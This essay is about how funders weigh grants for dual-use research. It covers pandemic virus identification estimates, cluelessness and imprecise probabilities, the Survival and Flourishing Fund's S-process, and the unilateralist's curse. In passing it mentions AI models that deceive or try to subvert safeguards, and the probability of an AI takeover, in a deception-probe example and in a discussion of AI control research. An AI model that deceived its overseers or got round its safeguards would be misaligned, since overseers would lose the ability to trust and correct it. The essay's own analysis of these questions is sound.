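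The adviser to donors suggests that it might be worth spending $1 million now to resolve much of the uncertainty about a $10 million opportunity next year. The research would pay for itself, on average, if it had a 10% chance of stopping a grant that would have achieved nothing. If the grant would also have done $10 million worth of harm, a 5% chance would be enough.

Investigating a grant's likely effects has no value if the funder would make the grant whatever it found. It also takes time, and a good project may lose its team while the funder investigates. Dual-use research is especially hard to investigate because the surest way to learn whether a finding would help developers is to make the finding and show it to them. A funder unsure about the three-person team's plan to explain why a larger model learns faster could instead describe the kind of result to a few trusted engineers and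 ask whether they would use it.

Studying a class of grants is often a better use of money than studying a single grant, because the answer applies to many decisions. If a $1 million study raised the value of each of the next 50 grants by one unit (again illustrative), it would be worth 50 units, more than Open Philanthropy's original example. This reasoning supports the foundation's 2020 decision to fund research into which goals are good. But the answers to some questions depend on how companies and governments will behave years later. No affordable study will settle those questions, which is one reason to consider a range of probabilities instead of a single figure.

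### The case of pandemic viruses

Researchers have tried to estimate both the benefits and the harms of pandemic virus identification, which assesses whether unfamiliar viruses could cause a pandemic. Supporters hope it will help stop dangerous viruses from spreading from animals to people and give vaccine developers a head start. Critics fear laboratory accidents and that publishing the results would tell malicious people which viruses to use.

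Esvelt, who works on biotechnology safety at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives a short version of the calculation in *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*. He counts three or four pandemics per century that kill at least a million people, and thinks at least 100 times that many viruses in nature could cause one. Identifying one virus and perfectly preventing its spillover would therefore prevent about a hundredth of a pandemic per century. If there is a 1% chance each year that someone makes and releases the identified virus, that adds about one pandemic per century in expectation, a hundred times as many as the research prevents.

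Esvelt's estimates of that annual chance range from 0.5% to 3%, which gives 50 to 300 pandemics caused for each one prevented. Benefit and harm would cancel at 0.01% a year, so the expected value would be positive only if the lowest estimate were more than 50 times too high. That fiftyfold margin is much larger than the sevenfold disagreement between superforecasters and experts about large engineered pandemics, but smaller than their hundredfold disagreement about the worst ones. The evidence for the range is thin, since Esvelt knows of only one person in history who would definitely have released such a virus if active today, a trained virologist in the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

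The short calculation favours the research by assuming that no laboratory has an accident and that prevention works perfectly. But it leaves out any benefit to vaccines, because Esvelt argues that scientists can design a vaccine in a day once they need one, and cannot test one in a clinical trial against a virus that has never infected anyone.

*Risk-Benefit Assessment of Pandemic Virus Identification* (Jeyapragasan, 2024), an MIT thesis, combined a fuller mathematical model with a survey of experts and found an expected value with the same sign as the previous estimate.

 

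The model included accidents and vaccine development as well as deliberate misuse. By its estimates, identifying one pandemic-capable virus could save lives by reducing natural pandemics but would lead to far more deaths through accidents and misuse, so the expected value was strongly negative. The estimates had wide margins of error because the experts disagreed widely about how likely misuse was and whether anyone would fund vaccines against the identified viruses. Jeyapragasan called the estimates exploratory. Because Esvelt supervised the work, it is not an independent check on the short calculation.

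Aatresh and Lipsitch (2025) separately tested the assumption about vaccines in *What is the relationship between viral prospecting in animals and medical countermeasure development?* They found a lack of evidence that finding viruses in animals leads to earlier vaccines. This supports Esvelt's decision to leave the benefit out, although a better-funded programme might achieve more than past ones did.

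*The costs and benefits of primary prevention of zoonotic pandemics* (2022) gives a more favourable estimate for a package of better spillover surveillance, global databases of virus genomes, tighter management of the wildlife trade and less deforestation. By its estimate, these measures together cost less than a twentieth of the value of the lives lost each year to viruses that emerge from animals, so they would pay for themselves by preventing one in twenty of those deaths. This is compatible with the negative estimates, because protecting forests does not give anyone access to a dangerous virus, and a funder can support it without paying anyone to test which viruses could cause a pandemic.

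Harms may also get more weight in such calculations because they are easier to quantify. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* explains that analysts can break a laboratory accident into steps and estimate each one from past records, whereas the benefits of research are much harder to lay out in advance. *A simple benefit assessment framework to support decisions on human pathogen research* (2024) notes that experts still argue for the public health benefits mainly in words, without estimating lives saved. An analyst who counts unquantified benefits as zero will tend to find that research does harm. In AI safety, the bias may instead favor the benefits, since applicants describe them at length and nobody has to document the harms.

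Esvelt could at least start from the number of past pandemics. A funder considering an interpretability grant has no count of past AI catastrophes, so its estimates of both benefit and harm would rest on judgements as uncertain as any estimate of the chance that someone releases a virus.

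## Deciding when no single probability can be defended

The last $200,000 of the three-person team's budget would pay for testing the deception probe on a much larger model. Suppose a reviewer puts the chance that this test does more good than harm at 55%. The reviewer can't justify that figure over 48% or 60%, because there is no record of similar grants to support one over the others. Yet the foundation might refuse the money at 48% and grant it at 60%.

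When the evidence does not justify any single figure, the reviewer could instead give an imprecise probability, which is a range such as 45% to 65%. This does not mean that one figure in the range is right and more thought would find it. The evidence supports the midpoint no more than any other number in the range.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

Philosophers call someone clueless who cannot tell which of two actions would have better consequences overall. Hilary Greaves distinguished simple from complex cluelessness in *Cluelessness* (2016).

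Her example of the simple kind is helping an old lady across the road. This delays both people by a few seconds, which changes whom others meet and eventually which children they conceive. Such effects do not fade with time. They are also unlikely to actually cancel out, just as someone who takes many equal steps, each forwards or backwards at random, is unlikely to end up back at the start. The typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. The unforeseen effects of helping will therefore almost certainly be larger than the help itself.

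Greaves argues that these effects still cancel out in expected value. For every story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does, so neither story gives a reason to help or not to help. This reasoning relies on some version of the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when no evidence favours any of them. Without limits, the principle leads to contradictions. Someone who knows nothing about a book's colour could give red a probability of a half (red or not red) or a tenth (one of ten colours). Greaves concludes that the principle needs limits, though nobody has worked out exactly what they are. A discussion note, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, rejects her distinction and argues that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

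In complex cases, there are definite reasons to expect an action's indirect effects to be good, definite reasons to expect them to be bad, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Greaves gives the example of a charity that hands out mosquito nets. Saving children's lives changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so the principle of indifference does not apply.

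A safety grant has effects of both kinds. A funder can ignore its effect on which strangers the researchers delay on their way to work. But the probe it funds might catch a deceptive model, and it might also help a company train a stronger model or give the company's staff false confidence. Those possibilities depend on different facts about models and companies, and nobody has an equally plausible story in which refusing the grant has the same effects.

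However, a funder can face arguments on both sides without being clueless. Suppose, for illustration, that the reviewer gives the first $400,000 of the budget a 60% to 80% chance of doing good, and that the possible benefit and harm are equally large. The expected value is positive throughout that range, so the imprecision makes no difference. Greaves also notes that choosing a degree or deciding whether to have children has the same structure as her complex cases, and most people manage to decide. A foundation's unease about a grant is therefore weak evidence that it faces a special kind of problem.

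### Three rules applied to one grant

As an illustration, suppose a grant yields +100 with probability p and −100 otherwise, while refusing it yields 0. The grant's expected value is 200p − 100. If p lies between 0.45 and 0.65, the expected value lies between −10 and +30, and it is zero when p is 0.5.

| Rule | Calculation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Use the best guess | At p = 0.55, the grant is worth +10 | Fund |
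| Judge each option by its worst expected value | The grant's worst value is −10, and refusing is worth 0 | Refuse |
| Forbid an option only if another is better at every probability in the range | Refusing is better at 0.45, funding at 0.65 | Either |

Philosophers call the permissive rule in the last row maximality. Greaves also considers a strict rule that forbids an option if another is better at any probability in the range. Here that rule would forbid both funding and refusing, but a foundation must do one or the other. She tentatively prefers a theory in which it is indeterminate which choices are permissible. The indeterminacy may explain why such decisions feel uncomfortable, but it does not make them easier.

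*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) compares several such rules and finds faults in all of them. The worst-value rule requires people to act as if the most pessimistic estimate were correct. It can also require them to pay to avoid free information, which is bad advice for a funder who could learn more before deciding.

Maximality can permit an option that is not the best at any probability. Suppose the foundation can also make a half-sized grant, with half the benefit and half the harm, at an extra administrative cost of one unit. The half-sized grant's expected value is 100p − 51. Refusing is better when p is 0.5 or less, and the full grant is better when p is 0.5 or more. Neither is better across the whole range, so maximality permits the half-sized grant. A stricter version, the liberal rule, forbids it because it permits only options that are best at some probability in the range.

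Another problem arises when people make decisions one at a time. Mogensen recounts a puzzle by the philosopher Adam Elga, in which one bet pays $15 if an event does not happen and loses $10 if it does, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. But if the probability of the event could be anything from 30% to 70%, maximality permits someone to decline each bet and so pass up the $5. Grants can offset one another in the same way, which is one reason to judge them as a portfolio.

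Mogensen applied maximality to a choice between the mosquito-net charity and one that grants wishes to seriously ill children. He concluded that a donor who cares only about doing the most good may give to either, because tiny changes in the chance of human extinction could outweigh the lives the nets save, and nobody knows which donation would make extinction less likely. He also doubted that maximality would oblige anyone to fund work on risks from AI, since there is little evidence that such work achieves its long-run aims. He did not insist that maximality was correct. He was inclined to believe that effective altruists' usual priorities were right, but he could not find a decision theory that supported them without understating the uncertainty.

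### How much the permissive rule permits

Maximality is less permissive than it looks, because the funder has to compare options at the same probability. Suppose a free precaution would reduce the possible harm of the illustrative grant from 100 to 90. The expected value would then range from −4.5 to +33.5, which overlaps heavily with the original range of −10 to +30. But the grant with the precaution is better at every value of p, so maximality forbids making the grant without it. Maximality would also forbid the grant if the same money could reliably produce 35 units elsewhere.

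The rule is also very sensitive to the range's endpoints. If p runs from 0.501 to 0.65, the foundation must fund the project, but if p runs from 0.499 to 0.65, the foundation may refuse. A reviewer who cannot defend a single probability could hardly defend choosing 0.501 over 0.499 as the lower bound.

In August 2026, an essay contest on the Effective Altruism Forum drew 76 entries (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*) and produced two proposals for getting more guidance from a range of probabilities. The winner, Elliott Thornley, argued that a funder can rule out any option that is never best, whatever the probability, because a random choice between other options does better. In the example, tossing a coin to choose between the full grant and refusing has an expected value of 100p − 50, which is one unit more than the half-sized grant for every value of p.

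Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposed measuring how strongly a range favours an option. One version divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. For the illustrative grant, this gives 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5. That is moderate support, since a score of 1 would mean that the lower end of the range was exactly zero. A small change to an end of the range changes the score only slightly. But the funder still has to say where the range ends, and one judge thought that its limits were too fuzzy in practice. The judges, who included Mogensen, did not award the top prize of up to $50,000, because no entry had changed their minds significantly.

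### Suspending judgement about AI work

Anthony DiGiovanni, another of the judges, takes the most radical position. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026), a summary with the same main title as Greaves's paper, argues that people have no justification for preferring any action over another on the basis of its total consequences for everyone. Many consequences have not occurred to anyone, and people understand the others too vaguely to judge how good or bad they are. The unknown effects do not cancel out, because discovering a new one would break the symmetry between good and bad effects. People who try to improve the long-run future have repeatedly discovered considerations that made an apparently good plan look bad, and DiGiovanni expects more such discoveries.

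DiGiovanni tested this on AI control research, which aims to keep safeguards working even when a model tries to subvert them. In two of the calculations, the research lowers the chance of a permanent AI takeover by 0.2 percentage points. If the chance of a good future under human control rises by the full 0.2 points, the research is worth +0.0010 on DiGiovanni's scale. If that chance rises by only 0.04 points and the other 0.16 go to outcomes even worse than takeover, which might include a war that stops anyone from ever settling space, the research is worth −0.0003.

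The two sets of inputs, which DiGiovanni calls wild guesses, show that preventing a takeover is good only if something better happens instead. This is easy to forget when a proposal defines success as takeovers prevented. But the inputs do not show that both sets are equally reasonable. A funder who believes that few outcomes could be worse than a takeover can reject the second set, which makes the range much narrower. The dispute is therefore largely about how wide the range should be, and DiGiovanni acknowledges that this depends partly on intuitions that are hard to explain to others.

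One critic replies that the argument would also rule out eating a sandwich, since nobody can put a limit on harms they have never imagined. DiGiovanni answers that people understand how sandwiches affect them and have eaten many safely. A research grant falls somewhere in between. Forecasters can predict whether a company will adopt a published training method within two years, and later check the prediction, but nobody can do this for the grant's effect on the next thousand years. A funder can narrow the range by studying the nearer steps, but the value of the final outcome is still a matter of judgement.

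DiGiovanni stresses that people who suspend judgement because they are clueless about total consequences can still act on honesty, compassion and other values. These values are less helpful to a foundation whose purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk. Honesty may require it to keep its promises to grantees, but does not help it choose between funding interpretability and funding evaluations. DiGiovanni's view is therefore inconvenient for funders, but that does not make it less likely to be true.

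### Setting aside what nobody can weigh

The third judge, Jesse Clifton, co-wrote *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that people set aside the effects they are clueless about and decide based on the rest. The paper illustrates this with Mogensen's two charities. The nets are worth 10 units to a child they save, and a wish is worth 1 unit to the child who receives it. Future generations get −100 if resources run out and +50 if they do not. The chance of running out is 30% after a donation for wishes, and somewhere between 30% and 80% after a donation for nets.

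The wish donation is then worth 6 units in expectation, while the donation for nets is worth anywhere from −60 to +15. A donor who counts everyone cannot say which is better. But only the effect on future generations is unclear, and if the donor sets that effect aside, the donation for nets is worth ten times as much as the wish donation.

The simplest version of the method ignores each person for whom it is unclear which option is better, which can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose that option B will certainly give 20 units to one of two people, but nobody has any idea which. Option A will give 10 units to the other and 1 unit to a third person. B produces 20 units in total and A produces 11. Yet it is unclear for each of the first two people which option is better, so the method ignores both and favours A because it is better for the third. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer to look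 for the largest groups for which, as a whole, one option is clearly better or the two are equally good, and to decide on the basis of those groups. Here this correctly favours B, which is clearly better for all three people taken together. Both versions can still rank three options in a circle, with each better than the next, though Kollin and colleagues argue that people can choose sensibly despite this.

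A safety funder could easily misuse the method by setting aside a project's effect on capabilities and counting only its benefit to safety. The funder is supposed to set aside people, or regions of space and time, rather than types of effect, and both effects fall largely on the same people. If it is unclear whether a grant raises or lowers the chance of a catastrophe in 2035, the funder has to set aside both the hoped-for benefit and the possible harm to people alive in 2035.

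The remaining effect might be a small benefit to people who use chatbots today. A donor can therefore still use the method to make a decision, but it may favour funding mosquito nets rather than the research. Kollin and colleagues accept that the method favours near-term causes. Even that is uncertain, because the nets will clearly benefit some people in the distant future and clearly harm others. DiGiovanni doubts that the best-justified versions of the method will give much guidance.

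### The case for a single best guess

Defenders of a single probability argue that people must still choose an action even if they refuse to choose a number. DiGiovanni attributes this argument to Soares, among others, and reports several more. Greaves and MacAskill argued in 2025 that consequences nobody has thought of pose no deeper problem than ordinary uncertainty. Others think that precise estimates lead to better decisions in practice, or that intuitions only slightly better than chance are enough to favour one action.

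DiGiovanni answers that having to choose is not a reason to favor either option, and that nobody has shown that intuitions about total consequences are better than chance. Supporting the claim about better decisions also requires some way to tell which decisions were better, but a funder will rarely learn whether a safety grant reduced risk overall.

Still, a best guess suits an organization that makes hundreds of decisions. It always gives an answer, and colleagues can see what would change it. It also lets the foundation compare a grant with the alternatives. If the next-best grant is worth 20 units, the illustrative grant's +10 is not enough. But the figure looks more certain than it is. Two equally careful reviewers could settle on 0.48 and 0.55 and make opposite recommendations. A foundation that uses best guesses should therefore also record the range, so that it knows which decisions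 a different estimate within that range would have reversed.

### Not wanting to have made things worse

Some donors would refuse the illustrative grant because they especially want to avoid causing harm, not because the probability is imprecise. Suppose such a donor counts harm double. The grant's value is then 100p − 200(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below two-thirds. The donor would refuse at every probability in the range, and would still refuse if everyone agreed that p was exactly 0.6.

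This attitude also differs from ordinary risk aversion, which is a dislike of widely spread outcomes. Suppose p is the probability that advanced models will be deceptive. If they are, the world will go badly and the probe will help. If they are not, the probe only speeds up capabilities. The table shows how good the world is in each case, in illustrative units.

| Decision | Models are deceptive | Models are not deceptive |
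|---|---|---|
| Refuse | −1,000 | 0 |
| Fund | −900 | −100 |

The grant still makes a difference of +100 or −100, but like insurance, it improves the worst outcome and makes the best one less good. Someone who is risk-averse about the state of the world therefore has an extra reason to fund it. Even the worst-value rule now favours funding. At p = 0.65, the worst case for both options, funding has an expected value of −620 and refusing −650. The rule favoured refusal earlier only because that calculation gave a world without the grant a guaranteed value of zero. A donor whose priority is to avoid making things worse would still refuse.

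There are some good reasons for this attitude. Most people think that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, and the people a grant endangers never agreed to the risk. Giving is also usually optional. Greaves observes that many people drawn to effective altruism give less than they otherwise would, or nothing, partly because they fear their gifts will be wasted or do harm.

Critics can reply that this puts the donor's record before the outcome. People who die in an AI catastrophe are no better off if a particular foundation did not contribute to it. In the insurance example, refusing keeps the foundation's record clean but leaves the world more exposed to the worst outcome. This objection is stronger against a foundation that says it exists to reduce catastrophic risk than against someone deciding whether to give away their own savings.

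A foundation might also count harm double because it suspects that its reviewers overlook harms. But if it has already lowered their scores to allow for this, the double weight corrects the same error a second time. If the extra weight is instead a moral choice, the foundation should tell its reviewers what the weight is, so that they can estimate p without adding caution of their own.

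## Combining reviewers' estimates of marginal value

A foundation that asks six people to estimate the value of the same project may get some positive estimates and some negative ones. It then needs a rule for turning them into a grant amount. The best documented rule in AI safety is the S-process, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses to distribute Jaan Tallinn's money. It favours projects that at least one reviewer is excited to fund. This is a good way to find overlooked projects when the worst a grant can do is waste money, but it gives almost no weight to a reviewer who thinks a project is dangerous.

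### From curves to grants

Tallinn chooses the reviewers, called recommenders, partly for their variety of views and partly at random. Recommenders declare their conflicts of interest and vote on them. A recommender with a conflict can answer questions about the applicant but cannot fund it.

Each recommender then estimates how much good different amounts of money would do for each applicant. In 2021 they did this by setting the value of the first dollar, the last dollar that would be useful, and the shape of the curve between the two. The curve was a straight line by default. If a recommender valued the first dollar to the three-person team at 10 and thought the team could use at most $600,000, the 300,000th dollar would be worth 5.

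The software does not let the value of another dollar rise as a project gets more money, so it cannot represent some dual-use projects. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a modest safety advance can raise risk while a large one lowers it. The marginal value curve for such a project would start below zero and climb above it.

Recommenders also put a value on "hold", which means keeping the money for a later round. They discuss their curves in several long meetings, using software that highlights where they disagree most. Once they have locked their curves, a simulation divides the money. In it, recommenders take turns giving $1,000 to the project where, on their own curves, another dollar would do the most good, until the money runs out.

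Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders to decide how much money each one has. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) explains that the "S" in "S-Process" stands for "simulation" because everyone can try out many ways of dividing the money before anything is final.

Mowshowitz (2026), who writes about AI and has been a recommender four times, says in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the core of the process has stayed the same since 2021. The fund has added a good deal around that core. Since 2024 it has had a Main Track with six recommenders and two smaller tracks, on fairness and freedom, with three each. An application normally also needs a speculation grant, a quick advance that one of 30 to 40 trusted people can approve before the round begins.

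For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give $10–20 million through the Main Track and $2–4 million through each smaller track. It added separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. It scheduled the main results for September and the other results for the end of November.

### An allocation with one strong objection

In this example, three recommenders each have $100,000 to divide between projects X and Y. All positive marginal values fall linearly to zero at $200,000. Cleo thinks X is harmful and values every dollar given to it at −20.

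| Recommender | Value of first dollar to X | Value of first dollar to Y | Gives to X | Gives to Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Ben | 2 | 5 | $25,000 | $75,000 |
| Cleo | −20 | 5 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Total | | | $125,000 | $175,000 |

Ana prefers X throughout, while Ben and Cleo start with Y. After 75 turns each, X has $75,000 and Y has $150,000. Ben now values another dollar to X at 2 × (1 − 75/200) = 1.25 and another dollar to Y at 5 × (1 − 150/200) = 1.25. From then on, the value of another dollar to Y falls faster for him, because Cleo is still funding Y and his curve for Y is steeper, so he spends his last $25,000 on X.

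Cleo's objection had no effect. The simulation uses only her best remaining option, so the grants would have been the same if she had put X at 0 or at −2,000.

Her grants to Y also increased X's funding. If she had kept her $100,000, Ben would have spent all his money on Y, and each project would have received $100,000. By funding Y, she raised its total by $75,000 but also led Ben to give $25,000 to X. According to her own curves, this did about 117,000 units of good and 500,000 units of harm. A recommender who fears one project therefore has to consider where colleagues' money will go once the other projects are fully funded, which is hard to do with 200 applications.

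The same thing can happen within a single project. Suppose two recommenders both value the three-person team's core analysis, but only one wants to pay for the final $200,000 of work on a larger model, which the other considers harmful. If they share the cost of the core analysis, the first recommender has more money left to fund the larger model.

The hold option only partly limits such spending. If all three recommenders valued a held dollar at 1, Ben and Cleo would together return $27,500, but X would still get $112,500. Ana would keep funding it because she values even the last of those dollars at more than 4.

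### Averaging the curves

An alternative is to average the three curves and allocate the $300,000 according to the result. The first dollar to X is then worth (10 + 2 − 20) ÷ 3, or about −2.7, and later dollars are worth less, so X gets nothing. Y gets $200,000 and the remaining $100,000 goes unspent.

But averaging treats Ana's 10 and Cleo's −20 as if they were in the same unit. In the S-process, a recommender's numbers only need to be consistent with each other. Ana could multiply all of hers by five, to 50 for X and 30 for Y, without changing any of her choices, and the simulated turns would produce the same grants. The average, however, would change a great deal, and X would get about $113,000.

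The fund could rescale each person's numbers so that the last dollar they would spend if acting alone is worth 1. The first dollar to X would then score about 1.8 for Ana, 0.8 for Ben and −8 for Cleo, so the average would still be negative. One drawback is that a recommender who sees few good projects puts a low value on their last dollar, so rescaling inflates all their other numbers, including the negative ones, and gives their objections extra weight.

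A vote on whether X does more good than harm avoids the problem of units, but X would pass by two votes to one no matter how much harm Cleo expects.

In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund introduced an averaged reviewer, the synthetic mean recommender, which at first used an equal-weighted average of every recommender's curve. In 2025 the fund described the weights as giving each recommender the same influence, apparently to deal with differences of scale. The averaged reviewer accounted for $1.69 million of the $19.01 million recommended in 2024 and $3.58 million of the $34.33 million in 2025. Individual recommenders still directed about nine-tenths of the money.

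The fund's announcements do not mention negative values, so it is unclear whether Cleo could enter −20. With simulated turns, the result is the same either way, because she would not fund X. But averaging protects against harmful projects only if reviewers can record that they expect harm. If the software counted her −20 as 0, the averaged reviewer would give X about $143,000, more than the individual recommenders gave it.

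### Vetoes and public objections

The S-process may once have included a veto, but the evidence is thin. A catalogue's AI-generated summary of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-process recommendations announcement* lists veto power as part of the process, without specifying who held it. The 2024 and 2025 announcements describe no veto for recommenders.

A recommender who objects to a grant can publicly disendorse it. The fund then marks the grant with an asterisk in its published results, but the applicant still gets the money. The mark warns other donors, and the objector loses some goodwill by requesting it. In 2025, recommenders disendorsed only two of about 90 recommendations. They may have rarely expected harm, or they may have disliked criticizing applicants in public. The fund does not publish their reasons, so an outsider cannot tell whether an objector thought a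 project was dangerous or merely bad.

Tallinn can refuse to fund X, since the money is his and in both years he could adjust the final amounts after seeing the recommendations. Cleo's best chance of stopping X would therefore be to persuade Ana in a meeting or Tallinn afterwards. Tallinn's power to refuse makes the S-process safer than its arithmetic alone would make it, but this protection depends on one person having time to read the objections.

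An objection may also come too late. The biotechnology company Ovelle Bio had been awarded a speculation grant of $305,000 before the 2025 round ended. The recommenders then recommended a total of $667,000, including the $305,000, though at least two of them publicly disendorsed the grant.

### Reading the 2025 results

The table shows where four of the 2025 recommendations came from, in thousands of dollars. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, SecureDNA screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences, and FAR AI does AI safety research.

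| Organization | Main Track | Freedom Track | Fairness Track | Averaged reviewer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovelle Bio | 559 | 0 | 0 | 108 | 667 |
| MIRI | 46 | 1,561 | 0 | 0 | 1,607 |
| SecureDNA | 1,423 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 1,500 |
| FAR AI | 63 | 10 | 170 | 676 | 919 |

Ovelle Bio got money from the averaged reviewer despite the disendorsements. Either its supporters' enthusiasm outweighed the disendorsements, or the disendorsements were not averaged in as negative numbers.

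MIRI looks like the opposite case, because the Freedom Track recommended $1,561,000 for it and the averaged reviewer recommended nothing. Once MIRI had the Freedom Track's money, even recommenders who admired it may have thought another dollar was worth more elsewhere. The averaged reviewer's zero therefore doesn't show that most recommenders thought MIRI useless or harmful.

SecureDNA also got nothing from the averaged reviewer, and so did four of the eight organizations that received more than $1 million. By contrast, FAR AI got almost three-quarters of its total from the averaged reviewer and little from any single track, as one would expect if many people liked it moderately and few ranked it first.

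Other features of the process also affected MIRI's figures. Its president, Nate Soares, was one of the six Main Track recommenders, and the conflict rules would have kept him from funding MIRI. About $1.4 million of its award was a pledge to match donations that MIRI raised elsewhere, and the algorithm gave a boost to applicants who accepted such pledges.

A better way to interpret a zero is to ask what the applicant would have received from a larger budget. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports the results of running the simulation with an extra $5 million and an extra $15 million. With $15 million more, METR would have received $1.21 million on top of its $548,000, while MIRI would have received only $160,000 more. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI does not appear among the published awards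 because the money ran out, but it would have received $360,000 of the next $5 million.

Tallinn's choice of whom to trust affected where the money went more than any of this. The fund had expected the Freedom Track to direct $2–4 million, but the track's three recommenders directed $13.99 million, about 41% of the total. The Fairness Track, which had the same planned budget and number of recommenders, directed $1.8 million.

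### How applications and deadlines distort the curves

Applicants can influence the curves by asking for more money. If a curve is a straight line that falls to zero at the amount requested, a team that asks for $400,000 appears to get almost no benefit from its last few thousand dollars, even if it needs them to finish the analysis. If it asks for $600,000, the 400,000th dollar appears to be worth a third as much as the first. A recommender who stops funding once another dollar is worth half as much as the first would give the team $200,000 in the first case and $300,000 in the second. For a dual-use project, this encourages applicants to add a larger and possibly riskier phase to a plan that was complete without it.

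In 2021, recommenders asked whether a project could backfire, but usually as one of several quick questions, alongside those about competence, trust and budget. When questions are this quick, an applicant gains by avoiding harms that a busy reader would easily notice, but a capabilities externality that takes an hour to explain is unlikely to come up.

The time pressure on recommenders has grown with the fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists $2.01 million distributed in a round in late 2019 and almost $35 million in 2025. The number of proposals rose from about 120 in 2025 to about 200 in 2026, while recommenders were officially expected to spend 30 hours on the work. That is nine minutes per proposal, or 36 minutes for each of the 50 they had to form an opinion on, before subtracting time for any meetings.

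In *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), published before the round ended, one of the 2026 recommenders reported working far more than 30 hours, struggling with faulty software and reading no application in full. The more serious complaint was that some recommenders' curves did not reflect their opinions. One experienced colleague's curves initially showed no value in giving any applicant more than $1.7 million, but the curves for some applicants changed after the two talked. The recommender also suspected that several people had left the settings for matching pledges at their defaults.

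The critic still thought the fund's grants probably achieved more than half of what a better system could with the same budget. Another 2026 recommender endorsed the post but thought the $1.7 million limit made more sense in context.

A staff member who works on the process replied with corrections. Recommenders had to skim all 200 proposals but did divide up the detailed work. The bug that had made skimming impossible affected three proposals, and the staff fixed it within a day of hearing about it. The edit log contained four cases in which the software had reverted or cut short the critic's notes. The staff member acknowledged that the software was not consistently good enough, but did not answer the complaint about curves that misstate people's views.

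Mowshowitz thought the specific criticisms were valid but the process was still worthwhile. He had sometimes spent several times the official 30 hours on a round and still felt short of time. He also noted that a single number for the value of a dollar has to reflect many conflicting considerations. A project with a large possible benefit and a large possible harm can get the same modest number as a dull, safe one, and colleagues who see only the curve cannot tell them apart.

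### The unilateralist's curse

If several well-meaning people can each take a harmful action alone, one of them probably will, because only one of them has to overestimate its value. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the optimizer's curse, except that many people are judging one project instead of one funder choosing among many projects.

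Suppose a project's true value is −1. Six reviewers each estimate its value with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 1, and each approves it if their estimate is above zero. Each reviewer has a 16% chance of wrongly approving the project, so the chance that at least one of the six does is 1 − 0.84⁶, or about 65%. The table compares several rules and shows how each treats a good project worth +1. All figures are illustrative.

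| Rule for six reviewers | Chance of funding a project worth −1 | Chance of funding a project worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one approves | 65% | almost 100% |
| Any two approve | 24% | almost 100% |
| At least four approve | 0.7% | 95% |
| All six approve | almost 0% | 35% |
| Their average estimate is positive | 0.7% | 99% |

Giving every reviewer a veto stops the harmful project but also loses almost two-thirds of good projects. Averaging the estimates works best by far, provided that the reviewers use the same units. If they do not, requiring a second reviewer's support helps, since it eliminates most of the harmful approvals and hardly ever blocks a good project.

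Real reviewers share many of their errors, because they read the same forums and talk to the same researchers. If half the variance in their errors is shared, the chance that at least one of six approves the harmful project falls from 65% to about 45%, but the chance that their average estimate is positive rises from 0.7% to almost 10%.

The S-process is close to the first rule in the table, though discussion and Tallinn's power to refuse limit the resemblance, and speculation grants are even closer. If 30 people with independent errors all evaluated a project whose true value was −1, the chance that at least one would approve it would exceed 99%. In practice, few speculators are likely to study any one request closely. They also have a reason to predict what the recommenders will want, which discourages eccentric choices but does not prevent shared mistakes. Speculators approved over $8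 million in April and May 2026.

### When funders decide separately

A team that the S-process rejects can apply to other foundations. With twelve independent funders instead of six, the chance that at least one funds the project worth −1 rises from 65% to 87%. The new donors expected from Anthropic and OpenAI would therefore make this problem worse, even if each were as careful as the existing ones.

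Funders can correct for this by raising their standards, without speaking to one another. If each of the six approves only projects it scores above about 0.9, instead of above zero, the harmful project gets money 16% of the time, the same as with a single funder. The good project still gets it 99% of the time, because at least one of the six scores is very likely to be high enough.

Funders can estimate a project's value better if they share their scores. Suppose projects are worth zero on average with a standard deviation of 1, and a funder scores one at +1. From that score alone, the best estimate of the project's true value is +0.5. If the funder then learns that five equally accurate funders all scored the project below zero, the best estimate drops to about −0.7. But a funder that refuses a project has not always scored it below zero, since it may have run out of money or may not fund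 that kind of work.

*Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes a platform that makes such comparisons easier. Several funders and their chosen evaluators rank projects in the order they would fund them, and by default they can all see each other's rankings. When two funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. If two funders with equal budgets would give a project up to $100,000 and up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 equally and the one willing to give more pays the rest. According to *Lightcone Commons*, the first round's grants have been decided.

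Habryka deliberately lets nobody block another funder's grant, because he wants people with conflicting worldviews to be able to work together. Funders on the platform therefore learn about objections but are not bound by them. For quicker funding, a donor can also give someone a budget for immediate grants and choose whether to review each one, rely on a checklist or let that person decide alone. A donor who worries about the curse could review grants for dual-use research and leave the rest to that person.

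Evaluators on the platform earn 2% of the money that funders direct through them, so they earn nothing for advice that leads a donor to give less. Rejecting one project doesn't reduce an evaluator's income if the money goes to the next project on the list, but an evaluator who concludes that a whole area of research is harmful, and has nothing else to recommend, loses income by saying so.

### Central or dispersed funding

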